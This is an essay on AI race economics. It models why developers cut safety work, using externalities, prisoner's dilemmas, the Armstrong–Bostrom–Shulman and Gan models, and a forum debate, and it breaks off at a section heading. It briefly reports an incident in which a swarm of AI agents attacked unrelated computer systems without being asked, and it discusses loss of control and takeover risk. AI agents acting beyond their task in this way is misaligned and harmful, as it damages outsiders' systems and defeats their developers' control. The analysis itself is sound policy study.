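# Private costs of losing an AI race and shared costs of racing unsafely

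## Who pays for losing an AI race, and who pays for an accident?

In an AI race, several developers try to build more capable artificial intelligence before the others do, because the largest reward goes to whoever is first. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta race for customers, investment and talent. Governments, especially those of the United States and China, race because they see the technology as a source of economic and military strength. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) noted in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that the race could go on indefinitely, with each developer hurrying just to stay ahead of the next.

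A company or state that loses an AI race bears most of that loss itself. But haste can also lead to a catastrophic AI accident or loss of control, which would mostly harm people who had no part in the decision to rush. A competitor that considers only its own losses may therefore take risks that the competitors would reject if they decided together.

### Why safety work takes time

The mismatch matters because developing AI carefully takes time and effort. Askell and two colleagues, all then at OpenAI, wrote that it involves better data, more testing, research into a system's likely effects on society, and sometimes new technical work to make the system reliable. A careful company must also be ready to postpone a release or drop a project. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues that the danger of losing control of a model depends partly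 on whether its developers will hold it back when something looks wrong. Rivals can use that delay to advance their own models.

Safety work also requires chips that a laboratory could use for other things. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, describes a laboratory that divides one stock of chips among serving customers, making models more capable and making them safer. In Gan's illustrative scenario, a laboratory at full speed puts half of its computing power into capability research and 5 percent into safety. Those shares are assumptions, but real laboratories do have to divide limited computing power among these uses.

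Even a selfish company has some reason to test its systems, because customers avoid products they know to be dangerous, and accidents bring lawsuits, new rules and damage to its reputation. That incentive weakens when further testing would mostly protect other people and a competitor is skipping it.

### Who bears which loss

| What happens | What is lost | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| A rival overtakes a company | Revenue and market share | The company, while much of the money goes to the rival |
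| | Money already invested | Its shareholders and lenders |
| | Jobs | Its staff and executives |
| A rival overtakes a state | Security and influence | Its citizens, and allies who rely on it |
| Haste causes a catastrophe | The developer's own business | The developer and its investors |
| | Customers' safety and property | Customers, who may sue or leave |
| | Other companies' systems and sales | Those companies, rivals included |
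| | Lives and property in other countries | People with no vote where the developer is based |
| | The prospects of later generations | People who cannot buy, sue or vote today |

Investors have already experienced the losses in the upper rows. According to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, a cutting-edge model costs billions of dollars to develop, at most five companies have paid for one, and three of them have little success to show for it. Their owners bear that loss. The security row rests more on judgement. Anthropic, which competes with the Chinese laboratories it describes, argues in a policy statement that China's ruling party already uses AI for censorship, repression and hacking, and is the regime most able to entrench authoritarian rule with the most advanced systems. If that is right, a state's defeat in the race would cause harm well beyond its own borders.

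Commercial defeat is different because the winner gains much of what the loser loses. If a billion dollars of sales moves from one company to another, that is a disaster for the first company but makes little net difference to the world. The private cost of losing is therefore higher than the cost to society as a whole, while the private cost of an accident is lower.

The lower rows are mostly forecasts, but one small accident in 2026 also affected outsiders. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, without being asked to. The incident hurt no one and did little economic damage. Amodei, who runs a competitor of OpenAI, feared that within six to twelve months such a swarm could take over the entire internet and do hundreds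 of billions of dollars of damage. The owners of the machines would pay for much of that damage.

*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes the general complaint that firms keep the gains of frontier development but don't factor the costs of catastrophic risk into their decisions to release and scale up models. This is somewhat overstated, because a large enough catastrophe would also hurt the developer, and any sensible developer would take at least its own losses into account.

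### A lake with five tanneries

Economists call a cost or benefit an externality when it falls on people other than the one who acts, and pollution is the standard case. Suppose five tanneries around a lake are competing for a large order that will go to whichever delivers first. Treating the waste takes time, so a tannery can work faster by pouring it straight into the lake. This fouls the tannery's own water as well as the water of the other four and the town, and the harm to the others is the externality. The tannery's own stake is what it would itself lose if the lake died, as opposed to what everybody would lose. Its winner's advantage is how much better off it would be if it got the order than if a neighbour did. A tannery internalises the pollution to the extent that it bears the harm itself, and so counts it when deciding how fast to work, and a fine would make it internalise more.

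An AI company could stand to lose everything it owns in a catastrophe and still count only a small fraction of the total harm. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) contrasts the textbook externality, which harms only third parties, with a catastrophe that hits every racer, including the winner. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) likewise models two firms that would both permanently lose their profits in a disaster. These firms care only about that loss, and the paper notes that they would find it easier to slow down if they also counted any of society's losses.

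Researchers disagree about how large the winner's advantage would be. Tan assumes that whoever comes second in the race to artificial general intelligence, a system able to do any intellectual work a person can, ends up with approximately nothing. Askell and colleagues were less sure. Late entrants to a market can use the frontrunner's research and learn from its mistakes, and some studies of business history find that they often do better than the pioneers. If the same is true of AI, a company can recover from being overtaken and has much less reason to race.

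### Two reasons to hurry

The tanneries have two separate reasons to skimp on treatment, which discussions of AI often treat as one. The first would remain even if the big order did not exist and each tannery had its own loyal buyers. Each would still treat too little of its waste, because it would save the whole cost of treatment and suffer only a fraction of the damage. In AI this is the hazard externality, the part of the pressure to hurry that comes from bearing only a fraction of the danger one adds.

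If a tannery is again competing for the order, but a pipe returns all its waste to its own well, it bears all the damage it causes. It may still cut corners, because working faster could win the order from a neighbour. This is the contest effect, the part of the pressure that comes from the chance to take the prize from rivals. Gan points out that some laboratory will get the prize however fast they all go. The laboratories therefore gain nothing as a group by hurrying for it.

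The contest effect alone can lead developers to skip safety precautions, even when an accident would harm no one else. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) model this in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*. Each developer either takes precautions, which requires money and time, or skips them and moves *s* times as fast. If a disaster follows, only the developers who skipped precautions lose their gains. Developers tend to copy whatever has worked well for others. When a big prize is close, they would all do better if everyone took precautions once the probability of disaster exceeds 1 − 1/*s*, but precautions spread only when it exceeds 1 − 1/(3*s*). If *s* is 1.5, skipping precautions spreads at every probability between about 33 and 78 percent, even though universal precautions would leave every developer better off.

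### From racing teams to market failure

The formal study of the problem goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute that *AI & Society* published in 2016. In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Chance sets each team's capability *c* between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a catastrophe.

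Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a catastrophe is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − *e* to a team, where *e* is called "enmity". A team with zero enmity does not care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a catastrophe. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) interprets an enmity of 0.4 to mean that a rival's success is 40 percent as bad as a catastrophe. Enmity is in effect the difference in value between winning and losing to a rival, on a scale where the difference between winning and a catastrophe is 1.

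Take the case where no team knows anybody's capability, its own included. With *n* teams, each wins one time in *n*. A team that trims its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning rather than losing is worth *e* times *s*. Against this, trimming adds *ε* to the risk of catastrophe in the one case in *n* where the team wins. Gain and loss balance at

*s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*),

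or at full safety if that comes to 1 or more. Set *μ* and *e* both to 1. Two teams then settle on a safety level of 0.5, which means an even chance of catastrophe, and five teams settle on 0.2, which means an 80 percent chance. Halve the enmity, and two teams take full precautions while the risk with five falls to 60 percent. At zero enmity nobody skimps, however many teams there are. Speed buys nothing in this model except first place, so all of its danger starts with the contest effect.

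Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that more information can increase the risk. If every team can see every other team's capability, the two-team risk in the example rises from 50 percent to about 67 percent, because a frontrunner can take only as many precautions as its lead allows, and the lead is often small. The model is simple. Teams choose once and cannot react to each other during the race, and their payoffs leave out effects on the rest of the world.

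In 2019, Askell and colleagues considered companies rather than abstract teams. They asked why market pressure, liability law and regulation, which keep most products reasonably safe, might fail to do so for AI. Buyers cannot judge how risky a complex model is, and developers and regulators have trouble measuring the risk themselves. The harm is also likely to reach third parties, including future generations, who are in no position to penalise the developer.

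They therefore described responsible development as a collective action problem, in which all companies would do better if all cooperated, but each believes it is in its own interest not to. If one company cuts its testing, its expected place in the race improves and the others' places worsen, so they cut theirs too. All of them end up roughly where they started, but with more dangerous products. To study a bad case, the authors assumed that companies care only about profit, though they did not believe this. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) adds that a competitor confident of winning may prefer the race to any arrangement in which it has to share the gains, so cooperation may not appeal to every company.

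Drug companies also profit from speed, but they do not race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues thought the most plausible reason is that regulation, liability and customers make established industries bear far more of the cost of their failures than AI developers do. On that view, the mismatch in AI differs only in degree from that in other industries, and law can change it.

The fullest current statement of the argument is in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote with guidance from more than 100 experts, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations. They class the problem as a market failure because the cost of developing a product does not reflect its total cost to society. Private companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and a company that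 delays a model to test it further risks losing market share to a less cautious one. Countries may face the same trade-off, particularly if they believe that others are not taking comparable measures. A system can also cause harm outside the country where it was developed. Bengio and colleagues hedge most of these claims with "may" or "can", and they do not estimate how much competition reduces safety.

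There is unusual agreement about the direction of the pressure. Amodei wrote that a race to the bottom, driven by commercial incentives, can make the risks of AI more acute. Karpf (2026) agrees without reservation in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, even though the article argues that Amodei should have much less power over the matter. The strength of the mismatch between private and shared costs remains an open question. A company that would go under in a catastrophe has a powerful motive for care, so we need to explain why that motive would fail.

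*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. If a president or chief executive expects more blame for losing the race than for adding to a danger that many others also contribute to, they would have a personal reason to hurry, in addition to any reason their country or company has. Whether blame makes the mismatch worse depends on how voters, boards and investors treat leaders who lose.

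## Why race if a catastrophe would ruin the racers too?

Imagine that two firms, A and B, are racing to build the same AI system. The winner will be worth $1,250 billion and the loser $750 billion, a difference of $500 billion. If both firms are equally careful, each has a 50 percent chance of winning. Either firm can cut its safety work, which raises its own chance of winning by 10 percentage points and lowers its rival's by the same amount, but also adds a 1 percent chance of catastrophe. A catastrophe would make both firms worthless and cost the world $1,100 trillion in all. The figures are imaginary, and the example leaves out any public benefit from getting the system sooner.

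### Why both firms cut safety

If both firms are careful, each has an even chance of winning, so its expected value is the average of $1,250 billion and $750 billion, or $1,000 billion. If A cuts safety and B does not, A wins 60 percent of the time, which would be worth 0.6 × 1,250 + 0.4 × 750 = $1,050 billion without the risk of catastrophe. The 1 percent risk lowers A's expected value to 0.99 × 1,050 = $1,039.5 billion. B faces the same risk but wins only 40 percent of the time, so its expected value is 0.99 × 950 = $940.5 billion. If both cut safety, their chances of winning are even again, but there are now two separate 1 percent risks of catastrophe, so each firm's expected value is 0.99 × 0.99 × 1,000 = $980.1 billion.

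| A's expected value, in billions of dollars | B is careful | B is careless |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 1,000 | 940.5 |
| A is careless | 1,039.5 | 980.1 |

A earns an extra $39.5 billion by being careless if B is careful, and an extra $39.6 billion if B is careless too. B faces the same choice, so both cut safety, and each ends up $19.9 billion poorer than if neither had. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side has the same best choice whatever the other does, but both are worse off when both make it.

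If both firms are careless, the chance of catastrophe is 1.99 percent. With $1,100 trillion at stake, the rest of the world's expected loss is about $22 trillion. The two firms' combined expected loss is $39.8 billion, less than 0.2 percent of that.

Neither firm has forgotten that a catastrophe would destroy it. Each counts its own ruin in full and still finds the risk worth taking. To see when this happens, let *a* be the winning chance that a shortcut buys, *W* the winner's advantage, *p* the added risk of catastrophe and *V* the firm's average value. Against a careless rival, cutting safety pays whenever

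*a* × *W* > *p* × *V*

The left side is the firm's gain from the contest, here $50 billion. The right side is the expected loss of its own stake, which is $10 billion, or $10.5 billion against a careful rival because the firm then has slightly more to lose. Fear of ruin does deter large risks. If the shortcut added a risk of more than 5 percent, both firms would be careful without any outside pressure, but a 1 percent risk is much too small to deter them.

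### Would the developers' own deaths make them careful?

The example counts only money, but the worst AI catastrophes would also kill the people who run the companies. Two writers argued over how much difference this makes on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good. Sharpe's (2025) post, *What if we just…didn't build AGI?*, described the race as a coordination problem in which everyone might privately think racing is mad, but nobody wants to urge caution while others surge ahead. Matthew Barnett, who had recently left the research group Epoch AI to co-found a startup that aims to automate ordinary jobs, disagreed in the comments.

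Barnett argued that an AI laboratory could not impose extinction only on other people, the way a factory can dump its waste on people downstream. The laboratory's founders and staff would die with everyone else, and its billions in equity would vanish. The main benefits of advanced AI, higher incomes and earlier medical breakthroughs, would also reach people everywhere, whichever laboratory came first. Barnett concluded that the laboratories only look as if they are racing. In this view, they disagree about how large the danger is and how much growth is worth, and each is choosing the pace it thinks best.

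The objection that a catastrophe would ruin the racers too is stronger than it may look. A developer that bears only a millionth of the harm from an accident will still make the choice the whole world would make if it also gets only a millionth of the benefit, because dividing both harm and benefit by a million doesn't change which is larger. Its choice will differ from the world's only if hurrying gives it a larger share of the benefits than of the harm.

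Carl Shulman, who co-wrote *Racing to the Precipice*, argued that developers do have reason to race, because so much depends on who is ahead. A company whose models are a few months behind may lose money on every customer while its competitors earn margins of 50 percent. Some leaders also care about power. Elon Musk helped found and fund OpenAI largely because he feared what Google's leadership would do with artificial general intelligence. The prospect of new medicines for everybody would do little to reassure someone with that fear.

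Shulman also argued that a racer counts only the risk it adds to what its competitors are already doing, rather than the whole danger. He described such a racer as reasoning roughly that if AI kills everyone, it will die whoever built the AI, and that its competitors are at least as dangerous as it is, so it should accept a little more risk of disaster for a better chance of winning. Self-serving bias makes it easy for almost anyone to believe that their rivals are more reckless.

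Shulman thought most company leaders who expect to succeed would like to take a year or two for safety testing and engineering as they approached very powerful systems. Competition would deprive them of that time. Shulman doubted that most AI companies or governments would want a permanent ban even if they had no rivals, because they think the benefits outweigh the downsides.

Barnett first answered that Musk is unusual, and that the heads of Google and Microsoft want ordinary profits. In a later comment, Barnett conceded that laboratories may take more risk than they would without competitors, because a slight lead can decide whether a company goes bankrupt or makes enormous profits. Barnett still doubted that the best pace for society was much slower than the actual one. Export controls, tariffs and regulation also slow AI down, and there the incentives favor too much delay, because delay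 harms the whole world while a few politicians take the credit. Barnett added that companies trapped in a race would lobby for a joint slowdown.

The concession matters because the two firms in the example race even though they want only ordinary profit, not power over anyone. Barnett's point about opposing forces is harder to dismiss, since governments could in principle slow AI by more than competition speeds it up. But a tariff on chips makes computing more expensive without making any company more careful with the chips it buys. Development could therefore be too slow overall and still be too hasty in its final months.

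### How much of the world's loss would a firm have to count?

The example can test both sides. Suppose that each firm also counts some losses beyond its own value, such as the lives of its staff, their families or strangers. Call these further losses *L*. Cutting safety against a careless rival stops paying once

*L* > *a* × *W* / *p* − *V*

With the original figures, that is 50 / 0.01 − 1,000 = 4,000 billion, or $4 trillion. Against a careful rival, it is $3.95 trillion. Both are less than half a percent of the world's loss, so a firm with even a slight concern for other people would stop, which supports Barnett's side.

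The developers' own lives would not add up to the $4 trillion needed, at least at the values governments use. According to Jones (2025), in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.’s existential risk?*, US policymakers value a life at around $10 million, so $4 trillion corresponds to 400,000 lives. If a firm had 5,000 employees and each had four close relatives, their 25,000 lives would be valued at $250 billion, a sixteenth of the amount needed.

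A chief executive deciding alone might choose differently. Someone who owned 1 percent of firm A would gain about $400 million, on average, from cutting safety, but would also take on a 1 percent chance of dying. A person who already has more money than they can spend has good reason to refuse. This seems to me the strongest case for Barnett's view.

If people race even though a catastrophe would ruin them too, they must want something besides money for themselves, such as power, their company's survival or the defeat of a rival they distrust.

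The firm would have to give more weight to other people's losses to refuse a less dangerous shortcut. If cutting safety still raises its chance of winning by 10 percentage points but adds only a 0.1 percent risk of catastrophe, the threshold becomes 50 / 0.001 − 1,000 = 49,000 billion. The firm would now have to count $49 trillion of other people's losses before it refused, equivalent to 4.9 million lives at the same value per life. A firm that counted $10 trillion would refuse the shortcut with a 1 percent risk and accept this one.

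It could then accept another. If the firms took turns until each had taken ten such shortcuts, they would be level again, and the chance of catastrophe would be 1 − 0.999²⁰, or about 2 percent. That is the same as when each took the single large shortcut, and the world's expected loss is again about $22 trillion. Shulman expected real laboratories to reach very high levels of risk this way, because each small addition looks minor beside the danger others have already created.

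The $49 trillion figure depends on the generous assumption that a shortcut with a tenth of the danger raises the chance of winning just as much. If it raised that chance by 1 percentage point instead of 10, the firm would again stop at $4 trillion. Small risks are therefore tempting only when they raise the chance of winning a lot relative to the danger they add. That is plausible for two laboratories that are nearly tied, and less so for one that is years behind.

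The example also treats each firm's shortcut as a separate danger, whereas Shulman's racer worries about whichever system wins. Suppose instead that only the winner's system can cause a catastrophe, and that it does so 1 percent of the time if the winner cut safety. If B is careful, A's shortcut raises the risk from zero to 0.6 percent, and A would have to count $7.1 trillion of further losses to refuse it. If B is careless, A's shortcut raises the risk only from 0.6 percent to 1 percent, and A would have to count $11.1 trillion. A firm that counts $9 trillion will therefore cut safety if its rival does, but not otherwise.

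### Could early AI be worth the danger?

Developers might also hurry, even without rivals, because they want the benefits AI could bring. In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) asks how much risk of extinction a society should accept in return for faster economic growth. The model has one imaginary planner who cares about everyone equally, and no competitors. Barnett used this model to support the claim that a dangerous pace can be a considered choice.

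In the 2023 working-paper version, AI raises growth to 10 percent a year, and each year of using it carries a 1 percent chance of ending humanity. Jones puts the value of a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, or six times what an average person consumes in a year. As people get richer, they have more to lose by dying and less to gain from further growth. The planner should stop using the AI when

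value of a year of life / yearly consumption = growth rate / yearly risk

The right side is 10 percent divided by 1 percent, or 10, so the planner continues until a year of life is worth ten times yearly consumption instead of six.

How long that takes depends on how quickly extra money stops adding to wellbeing. If every doubling of income adds the same amount of wellbeing (log utility), consumption has to grow 55-fold, which takes 40 years and brings the total risk of extinction to about one in three. If the benefits of money level off faster, as economists more often assume, the planner stops after two to five years and accepts a risk of 2 to 4 percent. If the yearly risk is 2 percent, the planner never starts. Jones says the yearly risks are made up, so the results show what the answer depends on and are not a case for any particular gamble.

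The prospect of longer lives increases the risk a planner would accept more than the prospect of economic growth does. In a second model, with a one-time risk of catastrophe, a cautious planner accepts at most a 2 to 5 percent risk for the sake of growth. If AI would also halve the death rate, the same planner accepts a risk of between 25 and 30 percent, because people who already have plenty gain little from buying more but can still enjoy another year of life.

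Jones also finds that rich people should be less willing to gamble than poor people. The leaders of AI companies are very rich, so a wish for higher living standards doesn't explain their hurry well. A wish to live much longer would explain it better.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, develops that possibility. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people, and Bostrom compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day. Suppose that people alive today have an average of 40 years left, and that successful superintelligence would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching it at once with a probability *x* of killing everyone raises life expectancy if

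(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below about 97 percent. The answer depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If success added only 20 years to the 40, the limit would be 33 percent.

The 97 percent figure comes from comparing launching now with never launching. Bostrom also models waiting while researchers make the system safer, and most of these models favour some delay. They also allow for people who care less about the distant future or would not risk their current life for a chance at a much longer one. Safety research should advance fastest just after developers have built the system and can study it directly. In many cases the best plan is to reach that point quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before full use. Old and ill people have reason to want a shorter wait than young and healthy people.

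Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, called the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom's analysis is narrower than a general case for acceleration, because it considers only people already alive, and Bostrom says that it does not by itself imply any particular policy. This restriction matters a great deal because extinction would also prevent later generations from living. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* found that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more. Developers who would die in a catastrophe can therefore still take more risk than would be right for everyone, including those not yet born.

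Large benefits may well explain why a developer without rivals would build dangerous AI, but not why it would skip the last round of safety work. Bostrom's pause of months or a few years is close to the year or two that Shulman thinks company leaders would take if they could. A developer that expects a rival to launch during the pause has a reason to shorten it, however highly it values a long life. Jones's planner faces no such rival, so we cannot use the model to work out how much of the real hurry comes from competition.

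### Do the racers believe in the danger?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superintelligence to kill everyone if anyone builds it soon, think that game theory is not the main explanation for why most laboratories carry on. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, accepts that such explanations are partly true. An engineer may think that quitting would hardly change the odds of catastrophe, while staying brings a large salary and a chance of power. Musk said in June 2025 that AI was coming anyway and that it was better to take part than to watch.

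They put more weight on ordinary human failings. Founders of new companies tend to be optimists, and people in a young field can become attached to an idea that would make the hard problems disappear. People also get used to risk. For decades, anaesthetists tolerated a death rate that turned out to be about a hundred times higher than necessary, and they brought it down in the 1980s with simple monitoring standards. They also suspect, though they acknowledge this is a guess, that some AI executives repeat the arguments about extinction without really expecting it to happen to them and their friends.

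The leaders' public estimates of the risk are not low. In October 2023 Amodei, quoted by Sharpe, put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation at 10 to 25 percent. Yudkowsky and Soares report that Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, once gave the chance of extinction within a year of roughly human-level AI as "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%". They compare this with the standard for bridges, which engineers generally design to have less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years.

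Such numbers fit several explanations. An executive who puts the total danger at 20 percent may believe that their own company adds only 0.1 percent, and so race for the reason Shulman gave. The executive may also agree with Jones's planner that longer lives justify the gamble, or may not believe the 20 percent at all. Telling these explanations apart would require knowing what the executive would do without a competitor.

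Differences of opinion create a further danger even when nobody is competing. If several developers can each release a system that affects everyone, the least worried one determines whether it is released. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. Suppose a system is too dangerous to release, and each of five laboratories independently has a 20 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe. If each acts on its own judgment, there is a 67 percent chance that at least one will release it. If they decide by majority vote, the chance of release is 6 percent.

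Barnett answered that the unilateralist's curse does harm only if the project is bad. If it is good, letting anyone go ahead makes it more likely to happen, while giving many regulators a veto makes it more likely to be wrongly blocked. That is correct. If each of five regulators independently had a 20 percent chance of wrongly blocking a safe system, there would be a 67 percent chance that at least one would block it. So the curse alone does not show that AI is moving too fast.

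Underestimating the danger is more worrying in a race. Someone who wrongly thinks a shortcut is safe will take it, and a better-informed rival may follow to keep up, like the firm that counted $9 trillion. Better evidence about the danger would help the optimist, and might slow down even a developer with no competitors. It would not change the behavior of the two firms in the original example, which cut safety even though both know the risk is exactly 1 percent.

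## Does shared risk or the contest to be first drive the speed?

The two firms in the last example had two reasons to cut safety. Each wanted to take the prize from the other, and each ignored the harm its shortcut did to its rival. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, built a model that estimates how much each reason matters. In the main version, three racing laboratories take 18 months to go from AI that can automate programming to AI that outperforms the best human experts, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If a common rule held all three to the speed that suited them best as a group, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would be about 6 percent.

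### How the laboratories set their speed

Gan calls the stretch between those two levels of AI the takeoff period. Each laboratory chooses a fixed share of its computing power to devote to capability research throughout the period. Safety research always gets 5 percent, and the rest goes to serving customers.

Computing power doubles every six months whatever the laboratories do. Better models also speed up research, so the same chips produce progress ten times as fast at the end as at the start. A laboratory that puts 50 percent into research therefore needs about 15 months to get halfway and only three more to finish. Halving the research share to 25 percent delays the finish only from 18 months to about 22, because a slower laboratory has more chips by the time it reaches each level.

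The danger has two sources. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), a companion paper, explains them in more detail. A model in use may act against its developers' intentions, so every month at a given capability level adds some danger. Training a stronger model adds more, because nobody yet knows how it will behave. Safety research reduces both kinds of danger for all later models. At the usual 5 percent share, a month of it removes about a twelfth of the danger still to come. Danger rises steeply with capability, and at full speed three quarters of it comes in the last three months.

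Gan measures danger as a hazard, the monthly rate at which a catastrophe would strike if none had happened yet. A hazard of 1 percent a month adds up to 12 percent over a year, but the probability of a catastrophe in that year is 11 percent because a catastrophe can happen only once.

### What is one more month worth?

The value of a month is the total hazard removed if every laboratory delays by one more month. At the racing speed, it is 8.3 percent. If the three laboratories took 19 months instead of 18, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 percent to about 73 percent.

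Delay makes AI safer only because safety research continues in the meantime. At the racing speed, the knowledge gained in an extra month removes 10.8 percent of the hazard, while the extra month of exposure to existing models adds back 2.6 percent. If safety research produced no knowledge, delay would only add exposure, and laboratories would not slow down, whether they were racing or following a common rule.

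As the laboratories slow down, each further month of delay becomes less valuable because knowledge has already removed much of the danger. They keep slowing until the benefit to them of another month no longer exceeds the loss from waiting, a point Gan calls the hurdle. The hurdle is different for racing laboratories than under a common rule, because the loss from a month's delay is different and because a laboratory acting alone receives only part of the benefit.

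### What does a month cost a laboratory?

A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys the stakes of all of them. If there is no catastrophe, each has an ordinary business worth *B*, and one of them also wins a prize worth *Π*. A laboratory with a chance *p* of winning tries to maximise

chance of no catastrophe × discount for waiting × (*B* + *p* × *Π*)

Money is worth less the later it comes, so Gan discounts it at *r* = 0.25 percent a month, or about 3 percent a year.

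Arriving earlier makes a laboratory more likely to win but doesn't guarantee it. Each month of head start multiplies its odds against any given rival by *e*^*κ*, where *κ* (kappa) measures how strongly the contest rewards speed. Gan's main value is 0.075 a month, so a month's head start multiplies the odds by 1.08 and a year's by 2.5. A laboratory that is a year ahead of two equally matched rivals wins 55 percent of the time.

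Suppose that each of three laboratories is worth $1,000 billion after allowing for the danger. Half of that comes from its business and half from its one-in-three chance of the prize. Waiting a month costs a laboratory 0.25 percent of its value, or $2.5 billion. A month's head start would raise its chance of the prize from 33.3 to about 35 percent. That would increase the $500 billion it expects from the prize by about 5 percent, or $25 billion. A laboratory that waits a month while the others carry on therefore gives up about $27.5 billion, or 2.75 percent of its value.

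Each of the three laboratories is responsible for a third of the hazard, so when one of them waits a month, total hazard falls by a third of 8.3 percent. This reduction is worth about $27.5 billion to the laboratory that waits, which just covers the cost of waiting. It is worth the same to each of the other two, which also gain $25 billion between them because one of them is now likelier to win the prize. The three together gain about $80 billion after the cost of waiting, but the laboratory that decides gains nothing on balance, so it has no reason to wait longer than it already does.

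The general formula follows in the same way. Let *N* be the number of laboratories and *π* the prize's share of their combined value (here one half, not the number 3.14). With a one-in-*N* chance of winning, a month's head start increases a laboratory's value by *κ* × (*N* − 1) × *π* / *N*. It also saves *r* in waiting. Against that, the laboratory counts only one *N*th of the value of a month. It accepts the delay if

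value of a month / *N* ≥ *r* + *κ* × (*N* − 1) × *π* / *N*

Multiplying both sides by *N* gives the racing hurdle:

value of a month ≥ *N* × *r* + *κ* × (*N* − 1) × *π*

If the prize went to a laboratory chosen at random, speed would not help anyone win it, so *κ* would be zero and the hurdle would fall to *N* × *r*. Under a common rule, all the laboratories wait together. No laboratory's chance of the prize changes, and the group counts the whole reduction in hazard, so the hurdle is *r*.

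With Gan's numbers, the hurdle is 0.25 percent a month under the common rule and 0.75 percent for separate laboratories without a contest. Racing raises it to 8.3 percent, 33 times the common rule's hurdle. Of that, 0.25 points come from discounting, 0.50 from the hazard externality and 7.5 from the contest effect.

### How much of the risk comes from each cause?

| | Hurdle, percent a month | Computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
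|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 8.3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Hazard externality removed | 2.75 | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| Contest removed | 0.75 | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Even with a research share of only 0.06 percent, the laboratories reach the end because computing power keeps doubling. After 69 months each laboratory would have about 2,900 times as much computing power as it started with, and 0.06 percent of that is more than all it had at the start. If the common rule could delay arrival by at most 12 months, for example because a foreign rival was close behind, the best research share would be 7.7 percent and the risk 47 percent.

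Racing carries 69 percentage points more risk than the common rule. Removing the contest cuts that gap by 63 points, or 91 percent, so the contest seems to explain almost all of it.

But the result is very different if the hazard externality is removed first. If each laboratory counted all the harm its own research adds, while still competing for the prize, its hurdle would fall from 8.3 to 2.75 percent a month, and the risk from 75 to 33 percent. The contest would then explain only the remaining 27 points, or 39 percent of the gap. Averaged over the two orders, the contest explains about 65 percent.

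The order in which the two causes are added matters because they multiply each other. Neither alone comes close to producing the racing speed. The contest by itself adds 2.5 percentage points to the hurdle, and the hazard externality adds 0.5. Another 5 points arise only when both are present, because a laboratory that counts a third of the danger will accept three times as much of it for the same chance at the prize. Gan's figure of 7.5 for the contest effect includes those 5 points, but they result as much from the hazard externality.

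### What if AI is less dangerous?

The 75 percent figure is high, and Gan also reports a version in which racing at full speed carries a 25 percent risk. In 2022, the group Samotsvety Forecasting gave the same 25 percent probability that misaligned AI would take over by 2100.

| | 75% risk at full speed | 25% risk at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Risk under a common rule | 6% | 4% |
| Racing hurdle, percent a month | 8.3 | 1.7 |
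| Share of the gap explained by the contest, removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Share explained by the contest, removed second | 39% | 20% |
| Average of the two | 65% | 44% |

In the less dangerous version, the hazard externality explains slightly more than the contest does. This is because Gan assumes that racing laboratories put 50 percent of their computing power into research, then works out how strong the contest must be to keep them there. That takes a fierce contest when AI is very dangerous, but a weaker one is enough when it is less dangerous.

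If the risk at full speed is 15 percent, the contest explains 35 percent of the gap even when removed first. If the risk is below about 12 percent, the contest explains none of the gap, because discounting and the hazard externality alone would push laboratories past the 50 percent research share. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10 percent for the overall danger. Gan notes that the risk from a full-speed takeoff should be higher, since these estimates include futures in which no such takeoff happens.

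A laboratory's speed depends on how much danger its leaders perceive, which may differ from the actual danger. If the leaders of the racing laboratories share Amodei's 2023 estimate of 10 to 25 percent, the contest explains between none and about two thirds of the gap, even with the order of removal that attributes the most to it. Their speed alone doesn't show whether the contest is fierce or they think the danger is small, because either would make them hurry.

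### Would fewer laboratories or open research slow the race?

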